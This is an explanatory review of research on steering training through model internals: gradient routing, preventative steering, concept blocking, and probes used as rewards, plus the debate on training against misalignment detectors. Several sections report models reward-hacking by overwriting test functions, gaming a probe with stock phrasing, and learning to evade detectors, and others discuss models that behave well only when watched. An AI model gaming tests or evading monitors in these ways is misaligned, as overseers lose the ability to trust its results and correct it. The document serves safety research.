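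Cloud and colleagues also ran a larger test, targeting virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons initially raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on virology text. After brief fine-tuning on ordinary text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was only 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text but 0.18 above it on virology. Most of the increase remained when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

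### Absorption

Anyone with labels good enough for routing could also use them to filter the data. Whether routing is better than filtering depends on what happens to the related examples that nobody labelled.

Suppose half the examples in the two-neuron network have labels. Labelled examples change only the first weight and unlabelled examples change both, so the first weight moves about twice as far as the second, and training ends near (1.33, 0.67). Deleting the first neuron removes two-thirds of the lesson, although only half the examples had labels. Filtering would discard the labelled half, but the network would still learn the whole lesson from the remaining examples.

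Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples builds a useful feature in the chosen region. This feature also reduces the error on related unlabelled examples, leaving less for the rest of the network to learn. Absorption can only work if the chosen region is active on the unlabelled examples too. A rival method that gave forest stories their own module and switched it off for all other data removed the capability only when every forest story had a label.

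Absorption may also help when a reward is incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond, but the training signal only sometimes indicated which of the two it had reached. The network had a module for each destination. When the destination was known, only the matching module learned from the attempt; otherwise, the whole network did. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module.

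With labels on just 1% of the squares, this agent did better than agents trained either with rewards for the known destinations or only on the labelled attempts. With labels on 5%, it did about as well as those agents did with six times as many labels. The result depends on the diamond module being able to navigate by itself. Cloud and colleagues warn that the part left after a deletion won't always behave coherently.

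In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much of what a model learns from unlabelled examples ends up outside the removable part of the network. They also changed the method, because masking an activation stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers through it, which disturbs learning elsewhere. Instead, they computed all the gradients normally and then discarded the updates to the protected weights. On some examples known to be harmless, they switched off the removable part so that the model learned to work without it.

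They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part assigned to Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens alongside the English. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the figure would be 100% by definition, because the model would still train on all the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

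To look for the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly new text would change each part of a trained model without masking. Spanish text would change the Spanish part much more than English text would, which fits absorption. But both languages would change the rest of the network by similar amounts, whereas absorption should make the changes from Spanish much smaller. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

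### Routing in larger models

Shilov and colleagues also used an automatic classifier's labels to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the routed model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. Routing required about 5% or 6% more compute. Restoring the routed model's biology performance to an ordinary model's level took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a strictly filtered model. It took only 13 million tokens for a model treated with a method that tried to remove the knowledge after training.

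*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each model has four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch on any combination, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

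Each method's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would have produced the same loss. A score of 0.60 on a removed subject means the model is as good at it as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, so lower is better. With complete labels, routing stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half the data had no labels, routing scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85.

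But with complete labels, a simpler method did as well as routing. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the special subjects, then trained a LoRA adapter for each subject. Routing was better only when labels were missing or when several subjects were switched on together. They attribute the advantage with missing labels to absorption but did not test this directly. They ran each experiment on models above 800 million parameters only once.

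The largest tests so far are in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The model could earn the full reward by solving a puzzle or by cheating, for example by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passed. An automatic detector caught only some kinds of cheating.

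Ward and colleagues added two sets of new neurons to the model and trained only those. Attempts that a detector flagged as cheating changed only one set, and all other attempts changed both. The detector never affected the reward, so training did not favour cheats that it missed. After the researchers deleted the set that had learned from flagged attempts, the model cheated 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating was also about 16 percentage points higher. When they trained both sets on all attempts and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, which shows that restricting flagged attempts to one set mattered.

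This doesn't show that absorption works at 8 billion parameters. During training, the model settled on a kind of cheating that the detector caught. Because this cheating already earned the full reward, training did little to encourage other kinds, and there were few unlabelled cheats to absorb. In smaller experiments, Ward and colleagues also did not find the clear separation between gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

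Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When instructed to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods led to too little cheating to be ranked. Each method had only one training run.

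Unflagged attempts change both sets of neurons, so routing can also put some useful learning in the set that developers delete. In several of the experiments, the routed model did worse at the intended task than a model trained with a penalty for cheating.

### Supplying a trait so that the weights need not learn it

Ward and colleagues suggest another reason routing might reduce unlabelled cheating. If the removable neurons already make cheating likely, a cheating example leaves little error for the rest of the model to correct. Preventative steering uses the same idea without adding neurons. Developers add a steering vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning, then remove it afterwards.

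This sounds backwards, but a one-dimensional example shows why it can work. Suppose fitting the data requires the activations to move by 3 along the trait direction. If the weights supply a shift of w and the steering vector supplies s, then

loss = (w + s − 3)².

Without steering, training ends at w = 3. If steering supplies 2, the weights learn only 1, which is all that remains when the developers remove the vector. If steering supplies 3, the weights learn nothing. If it supplies 5, they learn −2, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with.

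In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) used the method while teaching a 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts too recent for it to know. They were concerned that training a model to state unfamiliar facts might also make it more likely to invent things. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. With preventative steering, the model hallucinated no more than it had originally, and its accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the vector while the fine-tuned model was in use also reduced hallucination to its original level, but accuracy fell to 37%.

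In the example, the push on w at the start of training is 2(3 − s), which is 6 without steering, 2 when s = 2 and −4 when s = 5. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested whether steering changes the training push in the way this suggests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on deliberately malicious answers and measured the push on its activations along the vector for "evil". Training pushed towards the trait without steering and away from it with steering. They found the same reversal for five other traits and, for "evil", in three other models.

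Steering cut the model's "evil" score after training from 91.9 to 37.5 out of 100. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the vector's direction matters. Steering also worked on a model that already had the trait. After further training on malicious answers, its score was 61 points lower with steering than without.

The one-dimensional example can't be the whole explanation, though. In that example, if the push is away from the trait from the start, the model ends up with less of the trait than it had at first. But an ordinary model that began with almost none of it finished at 37.5. Steering also still worked, though less effectively, when Grant and colleagues removed this part of the gradient during training.

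Strong steering can stop a model from learning things that developers want it to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model could pick up from the same data. Without steering, 99.4% of the letters the model wrote after training were capitals. Steering strong enough to cut the "evil" score to 37.5 also cut the share of capitals to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the malicious behaviour but also blocked the capitals.

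### An audit of the side effects

Chen and Arditi checked for side effects with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that preventative steering left scores almost unchanged. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether the steering changed how often models comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination while adding the hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3, then tested the models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

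| Model | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector was supposed to prevent hallucination but affected refusals much more. Most of the drop in harmful compliance had happened by strength 1.25, when hallucination scores were still above 96%. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs on one model and trait, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the change.

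In this case the side effect was welcome. Without steering, the models fine-tuned on hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than the same models fine-tuned on sycophantic data (61% versus 8% for the Llama model). Training on hallucinations therefore seems to weaken refusals, and the vector may partly counteract that.

With the sycophancy vector, the effects were smaller and differed between tests. On the Llama model, harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest, another set of requests. On the larger Qwen model, compliance showed no overall change on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest.

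Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A change of a few points could easily be chance, as the variation between random seeds in other experiments suggests. The falls of 39 to 85 points on HarmBench are less likely to be chance, since they appeared in all three models and another test of harmful requests showed the same trend. This is good evidence that a vector extracted for one trait can affect another behaviour, but it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

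Preventative steering also looks much less effective against hallucination in the audit than in Chen and Arditi's experiment, but the two are hard to compare. Chen and Arditi steered every layer while teaching the model true facts, whereas Tang and colleagues steered one layer while training on data that directly encouraged hallucination, which would push the model toward it much more strongly.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

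Developers can also remove an unwanted concept from the model's residual stream during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the directions that represent the concept from both the activations and the gradients, so later layers have to fit the data without the concept.

Steering supplies the trait so that training doesn't need to build it into the weights. Blocking serves the same purpose by withholding the concept, so that training can't make the model rely on it, but the error that the concept would have reduced remains.

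Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine experiments, each with training data that showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the training answers were in French and recommended dangerous sports, and the model was supposed to learn only the French. They also added their own method, in which they first trained a LoRA adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then attached it with its weights frozen while a second adapter learned from the mixed data. After training, they removed the first adapter.

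On average, their adapters were best at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one. Preventative steering came next, together with a method that uses a prompt instead of a vector to bring out the unwanted trait during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning did worse on average. The confidence intervals were wide and the ranking varied between experiments, so the results are only modest evidence that supplying a trait works better than blocking it.

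Blocking worked better in a medical study. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) trained models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether patients would die within 30 days of leaving. These notes contain templates, separator lines and marks left by the removal of personal details. A model can use these artefacts as cues, although they contain no information about the patient's physical condition.

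Mu and Chen trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle or late layer and had a language model label its features from the text that activated them most. They counted a feature as an artefact only if three separate labelling runs agreed. During fine-tuning, they subtracted the artefact features from each activation vector:

h′ = h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

where zⱼ is how active feature j is, dⱼ is its direction, and the sum covers only the artefacts. If h = (3, 2) and an artefact with direction (1, 0) has an activity of 2, then h′ = (1, 2). Anything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in h′, so its imperfect reconstruction does not destroy useful information. The layers up to that point were frozen, and only the later ones learned. Unlike a preventative steering vector, the subtraction remained in place after training.

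Mu and Chen's most informative test compared blocking artefacts with blocking the same number of features related to mortality. Blocking artefacts improved both of the accuracy measures they reported, while blocking mortality features made both worse, so the benefit came from which features they removed and not just from having fewer of them.

The improvement over ordinary training was less consistent. In one setting, a model with ordinary training had an 83.2% chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived, and blocking raised this to 85.8%. But deleting visible artefacts from the notes before training raised it to 85.5% without access to the model's internals. With a model built for longer notes and blocking at an earlier layer, the figure fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.2% or 85.3% depending on the autoencoder.

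All the notes came from one institution, so the study does not test whether blocking helps at a hospital with different templates, where such cues should do the most harm. Mu and Chen also caution that some artefacts may carry valid information. For example, a note's format could reflect which treatment a patient received.

### Choosing among the lessons in a gradient

Routing and blocking require developers to decide in advance which examples or concepts to treat differently. With the intentional design that McGrath proposes in his Goodfire essay, they would instead choose as training goes on. To find out what his example of arithmetic in pirate talk would teach a model, he scores every feature of a sparse autoencoder against the gradient:

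scoreⱼ = average over tokens of zⱼ(dⱼ·g),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that token.

Suppose the text is a single token with g = (−0.6, −0.4). The arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0) and an activity of 2, so its score is 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2. The pirate feature has direction (0, 1) and an activity of 1, so its score is −0.4. The gradient points towards higher loss, so a negative score means strengthening the feature would reduce the loss. Training on this token would strengthen both features, but it would strengthen the arithmetic feature more.

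Mu and Chen used nearly the same formula to find which features affected a prediction, with the model's output in place of the loss. They checked it on 30 notes by removing features one at a time and measuring the actual change. The formula's ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.976 with the measured ranking, so this kind of score can be accurate for small changes in a finished model. Using it to predict learning is harder because many small updates add up and the features' meanings may change. The score is also zero for any feature that isn't active on the text, even if training is about to make it active.

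McGrath says that developers can't stop a model from learning pirate talk by deleting the pirate feature from the gradient and keeping the rest. The training text still contains pirate talk, so the model still has a higher loss if it doesn't predict pirate talk, and it learns another way to represent it.

A small example shows how. Suppose the amount of pirate talk in the output is h₂ + 0.1h₃, and the text requires it to be 1:

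loss = (h₂ + 0.1h₃ − 1)².

When both numbers are 0, the gradient is −2 for h₂ and −0.2 for h₃, so ordinary training reduces the loss almost entirely by changing h₂. If developers delete the gradient for h₂, training is slower, but h₃ keeps growing until it reaches 10 and the output contains as much pirate talk as after ordinary training. If they instead set h₂ to 1 during training, the loss is zero and h₃ stays at 0.

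McGrath concludes that methods should avoid working against gradient descent, and he names preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing among the influences on Goodfire's work. He gives no measurements for the pirate example, but his explanation fits the mixed results for blocking. In Riché and colleagues' experiments, the training answers displayed the unwanted trait, so a model without the trait could not fit them well. In Mu and Chen's study, the model only had to predict who died, which it could do from the medical content of the notes. Blocking a concept is therefore more likely to work when the model can fit the data without that concept.

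## Using internal readings as a reward

In reinforcement learning, developers can use a probe's score as the reward, which lets them train on an internal reading without altering the model's activations or gradients. The probe scores each of the model's attempts, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

### The difference between a reward and a gradient

Suppose a model has made a false claim and can either retract it or keep it. It retracts with probability p. A probe reads the model's activations and gives a score of s₁ if the model retracts and s₂ if it doesn't, so the expected score is

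J = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂.

The model has two parameters. One of them, t, sets p through the logistic function, so it affects only what the model writes. The other, u, shifts the activations and raises both scores equally without affecting the text, so that s₁ = 0.8 + u and s₂ = 0.2 + u. If p = 0.5 and u = 0, then

dJ/dt = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂) = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

dJ/du = p + (1 − p) = 1.

Backpropagating through the probe changes both parameters, but u moves almost seven times as fast as t. About 98% of the initial rise in the score comes from u, which has no effect on whether the model retracts its false claim. If the score is used only as a reward, training samples some attempts and reinforces the retractions because they score higher, which changes t but not u.

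For a model that writes a text y with probability π(y) and gets a score s(y),

gradient of the expected score = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)].

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, which makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second term describes how the score of a fixed text changes with the weights, and computing it requires backpropagation through the probe. In a real network, most weights affect both the text and the activations, so reinforcing a text also shifts the activations, but not necessarily in a direction that raises the score.

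Developers can also use a probe in reinforcement learning without using it to judge which attempts are good. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method in which a separate checker supplies the reward and a probe on the model's internal states only predicts it. Training subtracts the prediction from the reward. If the probe predicts 0.7 for a problem, a correct attempt counts as 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and a wrong one as 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. As long as the prediction does not depend on the attempt, the subtraction changes how noisy the updates are but not their average. A bad probe would therefore make learning less efficient without changing the goal of training.

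### Training a model to correct its own claims

Prasad and colleagues used probes as the reward to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, hallucinate less. Checking a claim about an obscure court case takes a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for millions of attempts. They therefore had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web search to check the claims in some 77,000 of Gemma's long answers, then trained probes to predict Gemini's labels. Gemini found about 5 million claims and labelled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, leaving the rest undecided.

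The resulting procedure has four steps:

1. A probe finds the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination and flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. For each flagged claim, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. A probe for corrections or a probe for retractions scores the continuation.

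For example, the model claimed in one answer that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then corrected the number to 7. A good correction has to replace the false claim with a true one, while a good retraction only has to withdraw the right claim. Each of the two reward probes scored a good continuation above a bad one about 88% of the time.

The reward for a correction was the probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so their scores were multiplied by 0.65. With a probe score of 0.9, a correction would earn 0.9 and a retraction 0.585, before a further adjustment that kept the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. A copy of Gemma also judged the text itself. Unreadable continuations earned −0.2, and continuations that were vague or maintained a flagged claim earned 0.

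### What makes up the 58% reduction

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure includes the probes running while the model writes, and 32 attempts at each continuation, from which a probe helps to choose the best. The detailed results make it possible to trace the reduction in hallucinated claims per answer:

| Stage | Hallucinated claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original |
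|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting the claims they fix or withdraw | 7.4 | 13% |

The last row is a net figure. The continuations dealt properly with about 3.1 hallucinations per answer but wrongly challenged 0.9 true claims.

If a developer releases the trained model without the probes, only the 10% reduction in hallucinations remains. With the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, the untrained model already had about 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained system had about 57% fewer without choosing among 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning added roughly 26 percentage points to the reduction.

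The largest part of the reduction came from how inserted corrections affected the text that followed. A model that corrects an early mistake is less likely to build on it, and may become more careful. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the untrained model's corrections and retractions produced about 25 points of this effect, even though only about a fifth dealt properly with the hallucination. Much of the benefit therefore came from interrupting the model at doubtful claims, whether or not the interruption was accurate.

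The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, a 7% drop, which is far too small to explain the fall in hallucinations. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point.

Training made the model worse at maintaining true claims that the classification probe had wrongly flagged. Roughly one in seven flagged claims was true. Before training, the model maintained between 29% and 44% of these true claims. After training, it maintained almost none of them, because maintaining a claim earned no reward even when the claim was true.

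In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote that it was not familiar with any such case, then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong this way.

Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the grades in the final test. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could have learned the same mistake, and Gemini would have graded that mistake as a success in the final test. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but doesn't replace an independent grader.

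### Why use a probe instead of a judge

The strongest practical argument for the probes is their low cost. Computing rewards with them for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Having Gemini grade the same 9.8 million attempts would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. The two reward probes were trained on about 628,000 graded corrections and retractions. At the same price and with one search each, those grades would have cost about $22,000, which reduces the saving on a single run to a factor of about 13. Developers could reuse the probes in later runs, which would increase the saving.

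An alternative that takes fewer resources is to ask Gemma to rate its own corrections in words. For each flagged hallucination, Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from the untrained model and chose one using either probe scores or Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. Choosing by probe scores dealt properly with 34% of the hallucinations, compared with 22% for Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more.

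Gemma's activations therefore seem to contain information about its mistakes that its ratings don't reflect. Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might not use such information. It may not be confident that the task calls for accurate recall, because it also learned to write fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. The part of the network that checks a fact may be only weakly connected to the part that writes the claim.

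However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma's ratings used none. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary reward model trained on the same verdicts. If that model did equally well, the probes' advantage would come from the labels and not from reading a model's internals.

### Whether this supervises the model's own internals

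During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so changing the learning model cannot affect the score of a fixed text. The second term of the gradient is therefore exactly zero. This protects against the problem with u in the toy example, but it also makes the reward depend only on the learning model's output.

The method therefore doesn't directly solve the problem of models that produce the same outputs through different internal processes. Suppose one model retracts a claim because it represents the fact as uncertain, and another retracts any claim that contains an unusual surname. If both write the same text for every training question, the frozen copy gives them the same rewards. But when asked about a real person with an unusual surname, only the second model would wrongly deny knowing about them.

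Cheap rewards can still help with underspecification because they make it affordable to judge many more outputs. At Gemini's search price, $3,818 would buy about 109,000 verdicts, enough for a little over three training steps. Millions of graded attempts are much more likely to include cases where the surname rule gives the wrong result. However, this improvement comes from supervising more outputs, and it depends on those cases appearing in training.

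Running the probes on the learning model would not be enough to fix this. At any update the model has only one set of weights, so each text still gets only one score. The update makes higher-scoring texts more likely, but it doesn't compare different ways of computing the same text. Reinforcing a text might strengthen the computation behind it as a side effect. To train the computation directly, developers would have to include the second term or alter the activations. Including the second term would allow training to raise the reading without improving the behaviour.

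After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations to help choose among 32 continuations. The model dealt properly with about 55% of the flagged hallucinations, the same as when the probes read the original model. The probes could therefore still rank the trained model's attempts, and a developer would not need to keep a second model running. But a penalty had kept the trained model's predictions close to the original's, so this tests the probes only after fairly small changes. It does not show whether readings stay trustworthy in general when a model is optimised against them.

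### A robot, an arithmetic solver and a coding model

An internal feature can correlate with success without being a useful target. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested this with Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found features that tracked the task and its phases, some of which were associated with success in a small pilot. They then had the robot choose whichever of several candidate movement sequences most strongly activated the selected features.

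The chosen sequences had much higher feature scores than random ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes, no better than when it chose sequences at random or used random features. Octo's normal procedure succeeded in all four, and the researchers' own sampling procedure succeeded in three. A feature that becomes active when the gripper nears an object, for example, could be active during most successful grasps, but activating it more strongly would not necessarily lift the object.

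Four episodes are very few. If five successes fell at random among eight episodes, a four-to-one split would occur about one time in seven. The experiment also involved no training, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have done with the same reward. It does show that researchers can optimise an interpretable feature without improving the result they want.

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a similar gap after training. Their half-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A probe ranked a correct solution above a wrong one about 98% of the time. When they used the probe's score as the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, but accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

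The probe had partly learned to detect a style of writing. In its training data, correct solutions contained stock phrases such as "step by step" more often than incorrect ones did. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every solution eventually contained at least three of the seven kinds of stock phrasing that the researchers counted, compared with 15% of solutions after ordinary training. In one of these solutions, the target was 25, but the model wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

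Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact checker prevented the collapse, because a wrong solution could then receive a reward of at most 0.1. But this works only when a checker exists, and the combined reward did not clearly improve accuracy over the checker alone.

A probe can also help by penalising one kind of bad behaviour while another reward covers the main task. *Steering RL Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, could pass coding problems by replacing the function that tested its code. Without intervention, it learned to cheat on 79% of problems. The researchers trained a probe on the original model's activations and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe detected cheating, without backpropagating through the probe. When trained with this penalty, the model cheated on 0% of problems, although the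 probe was right only 80% of the time during training.

A simulated detector that was right 90% of the time did worse. The model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%. Passing the tests earned 1, and the penalty was also 1. Because the detector's errors were random, a cheat earned 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average, and false alarms brought the average for an honest failure to −0.1. On problems the model couldn't solve, cheating was therefore worth 0.2 more than failing honestly.

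Random errors at 80% accuracy would have raised that advantage to 0.4, so the probe's errors were probably not random. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating. Penalising attempts to replace the tests, even in otherwise correct solutions, could discourage the habit that cheating depended on. This explanation is tentative because each method was run only three times.

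### What separates success from failure

A probe's accuracy on ordinary attempts doesn't explain these results. The arithmetic probe was more accurate than the probes used to reward Gemma, but only the arithmetic model collapsed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) likewise found that models could exploit consistent flaws even in very accurate detectors. With better-designed detectors, cheating in medical conversations and biographies fell from 70–100% to 0%. The study used both probes and language-model judges, so its results are more about detector design than the value of reading internals.

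The examples used to train a probe probably matter more. Nearly three-quarters of the corrections used to train Gemma's correction probe had failed to fix the error, so text that merely looked like a correction was unlikely to score well. Yeung and Ramaswamy point out that their probe was not trained on matched examples of correct solutions without the stock phrases and wrong solutions with them. The robot's features came from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct activations rather than to predict whether a task will succeed.

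The successful experiments also placed other requirements on the model's output. Gemma had to write something readable and specific, and Qwen still had to pass the tests. The arithmetic model was rewarded only for the probe's score. Its learning rate was also ten times Gemma's, and its penalty for moving away from the original model was one-twentieth as strong, although such settings are hard to compare between models of different sizes.

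The frozen copy may have helped too. Each round, Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the copy their probe read with the latest version of the model, so the activations used to compute the reward changed during training. But that copy was also frozen within each round, and the probe's bias toward certain phrases could have skewed training even with a fixed copy.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose starting by rewriting correct and wrong solutions in the same neutral style before training the probe. If the arithmetic model then learned to solve the problems with the probe's score as its only reward, the problem would be the probe's training examples, not the use of an internal reading as a reward.

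## Whether training on an internal reading ruins it as a check

When training raises a probe's score, the model may have improved, or the probe may no longer measure what it used to. Developers can't tell which from the score alone, so critics raise two objections.

One concern is that optimising a measure can ruin it, a problem researchers call Goodhart's law. Good models may usually get high scores when nobody has trained them to score well, but this may no longer hold once the score becomes a training target.

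The other objection is that developers need internal readings as a held-out check, meaning a test that played no part in training. A bad model might behave well whenever people are watching, and its internals may be the only place where the problem shows. Developers who have trained on those internals can no longer use them as a held-out check. This objection can hold even if the reading stays accurate after training, because developers would still need independent evidence of its accuracy.

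Models trained against a detector have sometimes learned to evade it. McGrath, who wants to use interpretability in training, concedes in his essay for Goodfire that "naive implementations do suffer from exactly this problem". People disagree about whether better methods avoid it, and about how anyone would find out.

### The "most forbidden technique" and Goodfire

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), a response to an OpenAI paper that recommended against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Under his rule, which also covers internals, developers should train only on a model's output, and not on what interpretability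 shows about how the model produced it, because interpretability is how they learn that the model is misbehaving.

In early February 2026, Goodfire announced $150 million in new funding at a $1.25 billion valuation, and McGrath published his essay on intentional design. In the discussion under *themanxloiner's shortform* (2026), a critic said there was now a company whose whole offer was measuring misalignment inside models and training against the measurement. The critic also defended the guess-and-check approach that McGrath wants to replace, on the grounds that developers who only train, evaluate and try again have some assurance that nobody has optimised the model's internals to look good.

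McGrath replied that he would endorse using such methods to train the most capable models only after someone had found a strong solution to this problem. He thought the leading AI companies were unlikely customers but did not promise to turn them away. The critic called the commitment a substantial update and supported research into how large the effects are, but doubted that Goodfire was the right company to do that research, given its commercial aims and its past use of agreements that stopped employees from criticising it. McGrath said its standard contracts no longer include those agreements.

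The critics' best argument appears in the replies to Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. If training on behaviour hides a problem, developers can still check the written reasoning and then the internals. If they train on the internals as well and the problem no longer shows up, it may be hidden there too, and they have no deeper level left to check.

The same commenter argues that the burden of proof is the wrong way round, because companies adopt a useful training method unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Companies would probably adopt a method that appeared to solve reward hacking even if they had no trustworthy detector left to confirm that it had. On this view, critics can object to Goodfire's methods without proving that they ruin the readings, because companies would use the methods before anyone had shown that the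 readings stay reliable.

Nanda answered that other researchers could easily test for such damage. But he added that, besides finding damage, they would have to show either that the method had failed at its purpose or that the damaged tool was important. This standard is demanding and partly confirms the critic's complaint. Outsiders can experiment on open models, but they usually can't test a company's unreleased model.

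The methods are already moving towards products. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review by a researcher at the safety group Aether, reports that in July Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models. The company also described using Silico to reproduce its work on hallucinations. McGrath's commitment concerned frontier training runs, so this does not break it.

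### What a passed check is worth

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why a detector can be more useful if developers save it until after training. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, so the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob advertises the prize and the sentence on a poster around the corner, so people can look up the translation before they reach him. Bob uses the same test as Alice, but a correct translation gives him very little evidence that someone speaks French.

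Suppose developers train 100 candidate AI models, 50 of which are bad, and good models always pass the detector. If the detector was not used in training and catches 90% of bad models, 5 bad models pass along with the 50 good ones. A model that passes is therefore good with probability 50/55, or about 91%.

Now suppose the developers train on the detector. This turns 80% of the bad models good, so only 10 bad models remain, but the detector then catches just 10% of them. Nine bad models and 90 good ones pass, so a model that passes has a 90/99 chance of being good, which is also about 91%.

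| | Detector saved for the end | Detector used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Good models | 50 | 90 |
| Bad models caught | 45 | 1 |
| Bad models that pass | 5 | 9 |
| Chance that a passing model is good | 91% | 91% |

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, gives the general rule:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models).

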